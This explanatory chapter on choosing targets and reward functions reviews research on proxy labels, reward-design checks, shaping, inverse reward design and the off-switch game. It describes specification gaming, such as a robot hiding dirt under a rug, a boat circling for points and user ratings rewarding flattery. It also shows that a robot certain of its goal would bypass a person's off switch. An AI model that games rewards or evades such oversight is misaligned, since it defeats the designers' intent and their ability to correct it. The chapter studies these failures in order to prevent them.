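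A team also has to make assumptions about errors in the observations. The system for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, measured a claimant's income over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 monthly paychecks on March 30 and April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. Measuring income was sensible, but the system did it badly. If a researcher used income to stand for socioeconomic status, even perfect records would leave out wealth, education and occupation.

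Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. According to *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven components. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also defines several of these. Five of the seven are especially useful for judging a target variable, and the last column applies them to the hospital case.

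| Component | Question | Cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually receive more care |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect of the construct? | No, since care that a patient needed but never received costs nothing |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Broadly, since costs rise with the number of chronic illnesses |
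| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Fairly well, since the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5 percent of active chronic conditions |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture something else? | Yes, access to care |

Cost does reasonably well on the three components a team would be most likely to check. A strong correlation with the construct isn't enough if the remaining differences follow a pattern that affects the decision. The same questions apply to a benchmark used to measure a broad ability.

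Tests of validity also apply to rewards. The user ratings in GPT-4o's training, for example, had face validity but poor discriminant validity, because they also reflected how much users liked flattery.

### Accurate records of the wrong situation

A target variable can differ from the quantity decision makers need, even when it seems to be exactly what they asked for. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) explains what went wrong in a 1995 project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to the hospital. A team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained models to predict which patients would die, and there was no reason to doubt the records of deaths. A neural network predicted the deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But a second model, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced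 a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

The team learned the likely reason from doctors, who knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients directly to intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, compared with 10 percent of other patients, and that intensive care cuts the risk by 60 percent. The recorded death rate for patients with asthma would then be 8 percent. A perfectly accurate model would predict a lower risk for them than for other patients, and a hospital that followed it might send home people whose risk without intensive care was 20 percent.

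The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, but the records showed what happened under the care each patient actually received. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. Better record-keeping can't remove it, because no hospital has records of what would have happened if every patient had received the same care. So the bias can remain even after a team replaces an obvious stand-in for health, such as cost, with a direct measure.

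Tal suggests a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a cesium atom free of all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Metrologists therefore estimate how far a real atomic clock's conditions depart from this ideal, and include that uncertainty when they calibrate other clocks against it. A team building a predictive model could similarly estimate how treatment affected its labels, and report accuracy relative to the quantity the doctors wanted. This estimate is much harder to make for medical treatment than for clocks, because it depends on assumptions about patients that may be wrong.

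### How teams end up with a target

The choice of a target often looks like a technical detail, and teams may make it with little discussion of its consequences. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months observing a corporate data science team, including its work on an auto loan project. They conclude that teams negotiate and revise how they formulate a problem throughout a project, but seldom explicitly consider whether the formulation is ethically sound. Goals determine which data a team looks for, but the available data and methods also change the goals. For example, an employer who wants personable sales staff may have no measure of personality and predict sales figures instead.

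Testing can miss errors in the labels. As Passi and Barocas point out, if the same process produced the training and test labels, a model that reproduces that process's errors is scored as correct. Arrests are a common proxy for crime, but they also reflect whom the police watch and stop, so a model tested against arrest records can score well without predicting crime accurately.

Faster tools could improve the choice of target by letting people try more candidates, or worsen it by drawing attention to accuracy. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested this with 48 students who had some training in machine learning. The students used survey data to choose a target for a model that would identify people whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. They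 could use any of ten survey answers, alone or in pairs, giving 55 candidates. The software trained a model on each candidate they tried and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it finds.

Each student did two tasks with different versions of the software, and 24 students used each version. One version made no recommendations, one recommended targets relevant to the stated goal, one recommended targets that gave high sensitivity, and one recommended targets with a good combination of the two. The software estimated relevance by using a language model to compare the wording of each target with that of the goal.

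Students who received no recommendations, or recommendations based on sensitivity, chose targets with higher sensitivity but lower relevance. The difference in relevance was more than one standard deviation. Without recommendations, students tended to start with relevant targets and then drift toward ones that scored better. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias, and suggest it happens because numbers are easier to compare than judgments of relevance. The students didn't seem to notice the drift. They rated their final choice as moderately relevant with every version of the software.

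Showing students a relevance score reduced the bias. That result is partly circular, because Guo and colleagues judged the students' choices by the same score, but the pattern held when they measured relevance from the students' own comparisons of targets. The researchers also picked survey answers for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted, so the study doesn't show how often such conflicts arise. Experts might resist a high score better than students did. Even so, it makes sense to judge relevance before looking at any accuracy figures.

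### A procedure for choosing the target

1. **State the decision.** The team should write down who will use the output, what they will do with it, and what they need to know to do it well. Passi and Barocas describe universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enroll. By one account, a university could split a needy student's $20,000 scholarship among wealthier applicants and earn an extra $240,000 over four years. The prediction could be perfectly accurate, but a university that wanted the most diverse class likely to graduate would need a different one.

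2. **List candidate target variables.** The list should include targets that are inconvenient to collect, and the team should rank them by relevance before training anything. For the care program, it might include total costs, avoidable costs, chronic conditions, and the improvement in health that the program would bring. Only the last is what the decision requires. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and none of the three retrained models tests that assumption.

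3. **Ask what else moves each candidate.** Besides the intended goal, costs depend on access to care, deaths on treatment, arrests on policing and user ratings on flattery. An influence matters most when it differs among the people or outputs that the decision compares. Tal recommends asking what the labels actually reflect, what they are supposed to reflect, and how that differs from what the people using the model want to know.

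4. **Compare the models on outcomes that none of them trained on.** Accuracy scores for different targets aren't directly comparable. In predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, Guo and colleagues note that changing how early the warning must come also changes the share of positive cases and the amount of missing data, which can greatly change the score. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing whether a proposed target predicts other related outcomes. The hospital experiment does this only in part, because its three outcomes are also the three targets, and each model does best on its own. Blood pressure or blood sugar readings would be a more neutral test. The team should also check who or what each model selects, since that is where the hospital's models differed most.

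5. **Ask the people affected.** Doctors explained the asthma result after the models had learned it, and could have warned the team earlier. Patients might have described care that they needed but couldn't get. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend developing predictive algorithms with the people they are likely to affect, and cite the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by criminal justice algorithms to speak at academic conferences. People can be wrong about what drives an outcome, so their answers are most useful for finding influences to test.

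### When the better target is missing or late

A team may agree that its target is flawed but have nothing better to train on. The outcome it wants may not be in any database, may take years to observe, or may be too hard to predict. For example, Guo and colleagues describe doctors who would ideally like a warning 12 hours before sepsis begins. The evidence available that early may be too weak for a reliable prediction, and a reliable warning 3 or 6 hours ahead could help patients more.

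Sometimes a better target really is impractical, but a team should check. The hospital's records already contained the chronic conditions that made a better target, and the manufacturer could use its existing training process. If the better measure exists only for a small sample, the sample may be too small to train on but large enough to estimate how the convenient target goes wrong. If the outcome arrives late, the team can test an early substitute on older cases whose outcomes it now knows, as long as conditions haven't changed much since.

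A target known to be imperfect is defensible if its errors wouldn't change the decision much. In the invented example, if both groups of patients had generated $1,500 in costs per illness, cost would have ranked everyone correctly by need. Tal similarly argues that, in measurement, a stand-in can differ from the real quantity, but the relationship between them has to be stable and well enough understood. Kitchen scales, for example, work well even though they are many steps removed from the official definition of the kilogram.

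Whether a target is suitable also depends on what the model is for. An insurer that wants to forecast next year's spending should predict cost, and the hospital's algorithm would have suited that task. The same score became misleading when health systems used it to decide who needed help. A team that keeps an imperfect target should therefore say which decisions the model is for, report the known errors separately for each affected group, and set a date to compare its predictions with the better target. If the model decides who gets help and its target is known to understate one group's needs, a lack of other data is a poor justification for using it. It would be safer to use the score for a less consequential purpose, or not at all, until the team has measured the error.

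## Rewriting a reward function and testing it before training

Once a team has chosen what to reward, it has to express that choice as a formula. In reinforcement learning, the formula is usually a sum of several rewards and penalties, with weights that the designers pick by hand. A bad weight can do as much harm as rewarding the wrong quantity, but designers can catch many bad weights with a little arithmetic before training.

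### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The most useful checks start with outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. For example, driving well but crashing halfway to the destination is worse than staying parked, which is worse than completing the trip successfully. The designer calculates the total reward for each outcome and checks whether the totals follow the same order.

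A reward can get the order right and still be dangerous. Suppose a crash earns −10, staying parked earns 0 and a successful trip earns 100. A driver who succeeds with probability p earns an average of

100p − 10(1 − p),

which is zero when p = 10/110, or about 9 percent. At this indifference point, driving and staying parked earn the same reward. A driver who crashes on 90 percent of trips is just above it, with an average reward of 1. By this reward, then, it is better to drive that badly than to stay parked.

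Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into a distance that people can compare with accident statistics:

distance per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

The 0.5 accounts for each crash happening halfway through a trip. If trips are 10 kilometers long, the example reward favors driving over staying parked unless the car crashes more than once every 6 kilometers. Designers who would rather leave the car parked than risk more than one crash in 100,000 trips need a crash penalty of about 10 million instead of 10.

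Some reward functions fail even the simpler comparison between a certain crash and staying parked. If the designers give the 100 gradually, as the car makes progress, a car that crashes halfway has already received 50 and keeps 40 after the penalty, which is more than it would get by staying parked. Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

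The other two had the order right but allowed far too much risk. By a rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would favor putting a driver on the road who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply, but the rest were meant to represent driving.

A realistic crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. The agent crashes constantly early in training, so it may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but recommend solving it without changing what counts as good driving. Designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

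### Checks on the individual terms

This table gives all eight checks, with examples from driving. Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four as a fault in the reward, and a failure on any of the others as a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of acting instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes, which discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian |
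| Order of preference | A worse outcome that earns more | A crash that earns more than staying parked |
| Indifference point | More risk than people would accept | A driver who crashes on 90 percent of trips beats a parked car |
| Loopholes | Bad behavior that the reward encourages | Driving in circles to collect points for progress |
| Missing terms | Results that matter but don't affect the reward | Passenger comfort, without which harsh acceleration costs nothing |
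| Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same result | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, which both count damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Weights that the designers adjusted until the agent behaved well | Raising the crash penalty after watching a trained agent crash |
| Incomplete description | Parts of the task that the designers never wrote down | When a trip ends, or how much later rewards count |

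The loophole check resembles Ng's comparison of a good output with a bad one. The designer edits a recorded trip just enough to remove the bad behavior, then calculates the reward for both versions. If the original has the higher reward, the reward function probably has a loophole.

The most common fault was shaping, which Krakovna and colleagues blame for the circling boat. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the center of its lane or for steering straight. The racing game's developers acknowledged that the cars didn't find the best route partly because they always steered toward the middle of the track.

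It can be hard to tell shaping from a genuine part of the goal. Rewarding a car for staying in the center of the lane is shaping. Nobody cares about lane position for its own sake, so giving up anything valuable for it is a loss. Rewarding the car for saving fuel could also make it less safe, by discouraging it from accelerating out of danger. But if people care about fuel and the weights are right, giving up a little safety for a lot of fuel can be a good trade.

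### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Some shaping is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give an agent hints without changing which policy is best. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. It could be minus the distance to the goal, so that states closer to the goal have a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

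F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

Adding up these extra rewards over a whole run shows why the method works. With the discount for each step included, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, the total is just −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

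A simpler bonus for progress lacks this property. For example, an agent starts five steps from a goal worth 10 points and has 100 steps, but the run ends if it reaches the goal. The designer adds 1 point for every step toward the goal and nothing for steps away from it. Walking straight there earns 5 + 10 = 15 points. Stepping forward and back for the whole run earns 50. The best policy is to pace like this for 94 steps and then walk to the goal, which earns 47 + 15 = 62.

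With a potential of minus the distance and γ = 1, each step toward the goal still earns 1 point, but each step away subtracts 1. Pacing back and forth now earns a total of 0, while the direct route still earns 15. Without the rule about the end of a run, an agent that ran out of time near the goal would get credit for being close.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that isn't a difference in potential may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of this kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterizing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

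The guarantee doesn't correct errors in the original reward. If that reward favors crashing over staying parked, potential-based shaping may just help the agent more quickly learn to crash. Designers therefore need to write the true reward separately from the hints so they can check it. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those described this separation or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

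### Penalties for known exploits

When a reward has a known loophole, a designer can add a constraint. The agent then has to maximize its reward while keeping some measure of bad behavior below a limit. Designers often approximate this by subtracting λ times that measure from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Osei (2026) tested such a penalty in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a world small enough to track every piece of dirt. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. The true reward counts the units of dirt delivered to the bin. The proxy counts the cells that a sensor registers as clean, but the sensor can't distinguish a rug from a clean floor.

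Osei first trained a robot on the proxy alone, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. It covered two cells and delivered nothing. For the second robot, Osei added a penalty of 1 each time it covered dirt, plus 1 if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out, and set λ to 2. This robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Both robots had a final sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24, so Osei couldn't tell them apart by the proxy.

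In this world the penalty measures the fault exactly. Every unit that stops looking dirty has gone to the bin, under a rug or into the robot's vacuum, so

increase in sensor score = units delivered + cost.

So if a designer could cap the cost at K, the number of units delivered would be at least the increase in sensor score minus K. Osei proves this but did not train a robot with such a cap. By the same equation, the increase in sensor score minus the cost is exactly the true reward, so anyone who can calculate the cost could have rewarded the robot for deliveries directly.

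The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the experiment, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back toward the first robot's level. So the demonstrations seem to have been essential.

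Some of the reported figures are also doubtful. Osei describes the second robot's final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the robot covered nothing and still had a cost of 1, so it must have ended the run holding a unit. The first robot's sensor score of 23 implies that three cells stopped looking dirty, but the check of the equation uses two.

The larger limitation is that a penalty like this covers only exploits the designer has already found. Osei built the world with two ways to cheat and penalized both. If the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor couldn't see it, the sensor score would rise without a penalty and the equation would fail. Osei also tested only one arrangement of the grid. Constraints are still useful when designers can state a requirement directly, and Roy's *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a framework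 for doing so with one family of constraints. Roy concludes that no single method of specifying rewards suits every application.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

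Designers risk fitting the reward to a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats some alternative in the setup where the designers tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups. They looked for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. An agent is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

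A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 such functions by the true scores of the agents that learned from them. When they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor, the new rankings had little correlation with the old ones.

This can also distort research on algorithms. Suppose researchers tune a reward for a complete algorithm, then remove one component and see the score fall. The score may have fallen because the component is useful, or because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

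Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for this game, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. The experts overfit the reward in 68 percent of cases. More seriously, 53 percent of them wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended, even though the game is played on a tiny grid.

The researchers trace some of these mistakes to a misunderstanding of rewards. Experts tended to grade each situation by how good it looked, but the agent maximizes its total reward over time. Suppose an expert gives the agent 1 point for each step when it isn't hungry, 0.7 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is hungry and thirsty. These grades look sensible, and the agent earns the most when it isn't hungry.

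Now let the food and water be six steps apart. An agent that eats until it gets thirsty can eat for about ten steps, then has to spend six steps walking to the water while thirsty and six walking back. Ignoring the time it takes to drink, it earns

10 × 1 − 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.2

over 22 steps, or about 0.37 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty only about one step in eleven, so it earns about 0.55 per step without ever eating. The expert could have found the fault by adding up the rewards for these two plans, just as a driving designer can compare a crash with a parked car.

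Some trial and error is reasonable. Knox and colleagues see no problem with designers tuning hints that they keep separate from the true reward. They also accept changes to the true reward when designers learn more about what they want by watching the agent. For example, designers who see an agent brake violently may realize that they forgot passenger comfort. But if they lower the crash penalty only because the agent learns faster that way, they have changed the task to suit the algorithm.

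It helps to test behavior against criteria that aren't part of the reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote and revised rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping, and used them like unit tests for software. Because the rewards did not contain these criteria, a falling count was separate evidence of improvement. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, takes another approach and treats a hand-written reward as only a clue to what its designer wants.

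### Automating the search

A language model can now do much of this tuning. In iterative reward design, it writes several reward functions as code, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on each. The language model then uses the results to revise the more promising reward functions. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the best of the first eight reward functions led to a success rate of 89 percent, and the worst led to a rate of zero.

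*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on simulated robot tasks. One method, which keeps a varied population of reward functions instead of only the best one, did well on all four sets of tasks, but the other five were hard to separate. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final version
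- summarizing the training results before giving them to the language model
- ranking reward functions by how often the policy completes the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

Better search doesn't necessarily produce the intended behavior. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each completed its task and did so naturally. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

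For the humanoid tasks, the researchers showed that the benchmark's reward was at fault. They wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop along facing backward or rock in place, and these scripts earned about as much reward as the trained policies did for walking and crawling.

Watching the videos wasn't always enough to judge success either. The raters' judgments of task completion correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for the robot arm, but at only 0.36 for the patient-care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid. Contact force and exact speed are hard to see on video, so a person or model judging these tasks also needs the measurements. These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the research, but the scripted policies don't depend on fine judgments.

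The researchers also measured how far each generated reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a method that ignores potential-based shaping. Five rounds of revision usually did not bring the rewards closer to it, and closeness hardly predicted how well a policy scored. A reward that trains a policy well can therefore be quite different from the one used to judge the policy. This fits with what Booth and colleagues found but doesn't settle whether automated search overfits, because the study used the same learning algorithm within each set of tasks. A team that uses a generated reward should try it with a second algorithm and run the same arithmetic checks on it as on a hand-written one.

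### When to include the cost of errors

A formula that correctly expresses what people want can still be a poor one to train on. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Developers often account for this by giving missed cases more weight in the loss. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that it can be better to leave the weights out of training and apply them afterwards.

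They trained image classifiers in two ways. In weighted training, the loss counted one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times as heavily as any other. In the alternative, the classifier trained with the ordinary loss, which encourages accurate probabilities, and the researchers then adjusted its predictions. With only two classes, if the classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia as q, the adjusted prediction is

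99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q).

They tested both versions on new images and measured the weighted loss, the objective used in weighted training. They also measured utility, the value of the final classifications when correct answers are weighted the same way. The table shows averages over five training runs, and a lower loss is better.

| Class given 99 times the weight | Loss with weighted training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Change in utility |
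|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | +5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | +2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | None |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | None |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of image | 0.033 | 0.024 | +0.1% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds of image | 0.188 | 0.159 | +0.9% |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower loss than weighted training in every row. For pneumonia, the worst of the five runs with this method beat the best run with weighted training. The final classifications improved less, and sometimes not at all, because a better probability often leads to the same decision. Without the adjustment, classifiers trained with the ordinary loss did significantly worse by these measures than those trained with the weighted loss.

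Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a loss encourages: choosing the right answer given what the classifier has learned, and learning more about the images. The weights improve the choice. With weights of 99 to 1, a doctor should treat a 1 percent chance of pneumonia as seriously as a 99 percent chance that the patient is healthy, so the formula turns 1 percent into 50 percent. But it also turns 20 percent into 96 and 50 percent into 99. Once nearly every suspicious image gets a prediction close to 100 percent, learning to tell those images apart does little to reduce the loss.

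Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 50 percent chance of pneumonia, then learns to divide them into two equal groups with chances of 20 and 80 percent. With the ordinary loss, this lowers the average loss by 0.19. With weights in the ratio 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, it lowers the loss by only about 0.008. Training works by reducing the loss, so the weighted loss pushes the classifier much less strongly toward learning this distinction. Making both weights larger wouldn't help, because developers would have to reduce the size of the training steps to compensate.

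This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, which in the two-class example means below about 1 percent. Only 0.3 percent of the training images showed pneumonia, so many images may have fallen in that range. The finding also covers only classification, where a system makes a prediction and someone can adjust it before acting. A driving agent's crash penalty affects which actions it tries and what it learns from them, so leaving the penalty out until after training could be disastrous.

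A team can easily test the alternative for a classifier by training one version with the weights and one without, adjusting the second after training, and comparing them on held-out cases using the costs it cares about. If the unweighted version does as well, it has another advantage, which is that a hospital can change the adjustment without retraining if it later revises the cost of a missed case.

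## Inferring the objective from people and acting while it is uncertain

An agent maximizes even a carefully tested reward function as written. The alternative is to treat what people write, choose or do as evidence about the intended goal, and to let the agent stay uncertain about anything the evidence doesn't settle.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt and so leaves lava out of the reward. If the robot later comes to a stretch of lava and follows the reward literally, it may go straight across.

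Their method works backward from the written reward to the rewards the designer might have meant. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × P(written reward | true reward).

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of each possible true reward before the robot sees the written one. The second factor requires a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

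P(written reward | true reward) = exp(β × value) ÷ Z.

Here "value" is the true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward. The number β measures the designer's skill. When β is zero, the designer chooses a reward at random, and when it is high, the designer almost always chooses the best one. Z is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

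Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training map has two routes to the target, one with six steps on dirt and the other with four on grass. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. A step on grass may or may not subtract 2 more, and crossing lava may add or subtract 10. The designer can write a reward that penalizes grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that ignores grass, which sends it across the grass.

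If grass really is worse than dirt, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the designer penalizes grass with probability e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8 percent. If grass is no worse than dirt, the grass route is worth −4, and the probability is 11.9 percent. The robot sees that the designer did penalize grass.

| Possible true reward | Prior | Probability of penalizing grass | Posterior |
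|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costly, lava −10 | 25% | 99.8% | 45% |
| Grass costly, lava +10 | 25% | 99.8% | 45% |
| Grass harmless, lava −10 | 25% | 11.9% | 5% |
| Grass harmless, lava +10 | 25% | 11.9% | 5% |

The probability that grass is bad rises from 50 to 89 percent. The probability that lava is bad stays at 50 percent, because the training map has no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about it.

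Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a new map offers three steps across lava or seven on dirt. The two possible values of lava average to zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward compares −3 with −7 and crosses. A risk-averse robot plans for the worst reward it considers possible, so it compares −13 with −7 and goes around. It would also go around if the unfamiliar ground were gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

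### Lavaland

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps included 5 percent lava.

In the two easier versions, the robot could read the type of ground directly. The first repeated the problem of the forgotten lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written reward happened to rely on one sensor, though relying on the other would have worked equally well in training. In both versions, a robot that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case avoided the lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. In the second version, it went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

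The harder versions gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell instead of a label. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, the results were close to those of the easier versions. When the reward depended on a classifier with only those three categories, every method did much worse. The classifier had to assign each lava cell to one of the three, and had a fair chance of labeling at least one as the target.

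The robot planned for the worst case using a sample of possible true rewards. Choosing the worst reward separately at each step was substantially more robust than choosing one for the whole route, because a whole-route plan is safe only if at least one reward in the sample is pessimistic about every kind of ground.

All of this relies on a model of the designer that treats mistakes as random and independent. Real designers make systematic mistakes. Booth and colleagues, for example, found that they tend to grade each situation by how good it looks. Suppose that grass is harmless in the example above, but the designer penalizes it out of habit on three similar maps. A robot that treats the three penalties as independent evidence becomes 99.8 percent sure that grass is harmful, so the extra maps only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

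The true reward also has to be among those the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of measured features. They note that if the only features were the colors of the cells, probably no such sum would match what the designer wanted. Each inference also requires solving many planning problems, which so far limits the method to small environments.

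### When waiting for a person has value

A system that is uncertain of its goal can consult someone who knows it. An assistance game models this situation. The person and the system share a reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The system can earn more by finding out, so its own objective can give it a reason to ask questions or defer to the person.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a very simple case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

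Δ = E[U × probability that the person allows the action] − max{E[U], 0}.

If the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one, waiting can't be worse than the alternatives. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that U is 10 and a 30 percent chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and waiting is worth 7 because the person blocks the bad case.

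People make mistakes, and how much this matters depends on the robot's confidence. If the person judges correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 7p − 6(1 − p), which is more than 1 when p is above about 54 percent. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that U is 10, the person has to be right more than about 90 percent of the time for waiting to be better. If the robot is certain the action is good, it will bypass anyone who might wrongly block it.

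For a belief shaped like a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is how steeply, on average, the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty increases the first term, provided that the person's decisions respond to U.

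The conclusion therefore depends on several assumptions. The robot has to aim for the person's benefit and be uncertain what that requires. The person's decisions have to be reasonably good. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The person also has to be the only source of information about the goal, since otherwise the robot might do better to disable the switch and learn about the goal elsewhere before deciding. The game also assumes that waiting has no downside, although in practice it often does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational, in a model where the robot estimates the person's preferences from a signal. It finds that uncertainty is then necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but not that uncertainty is enough.

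Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible. In *The Off-Switch Game*'s calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

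Working alone, a simulated player completed 70.8 percent of the house with an average of 200 building actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm gave no help, because most of its early blocks were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict the player's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. With its help, the player completed 79.8 percent of the house and needed 158 actions. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case the assistant had built a wall too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

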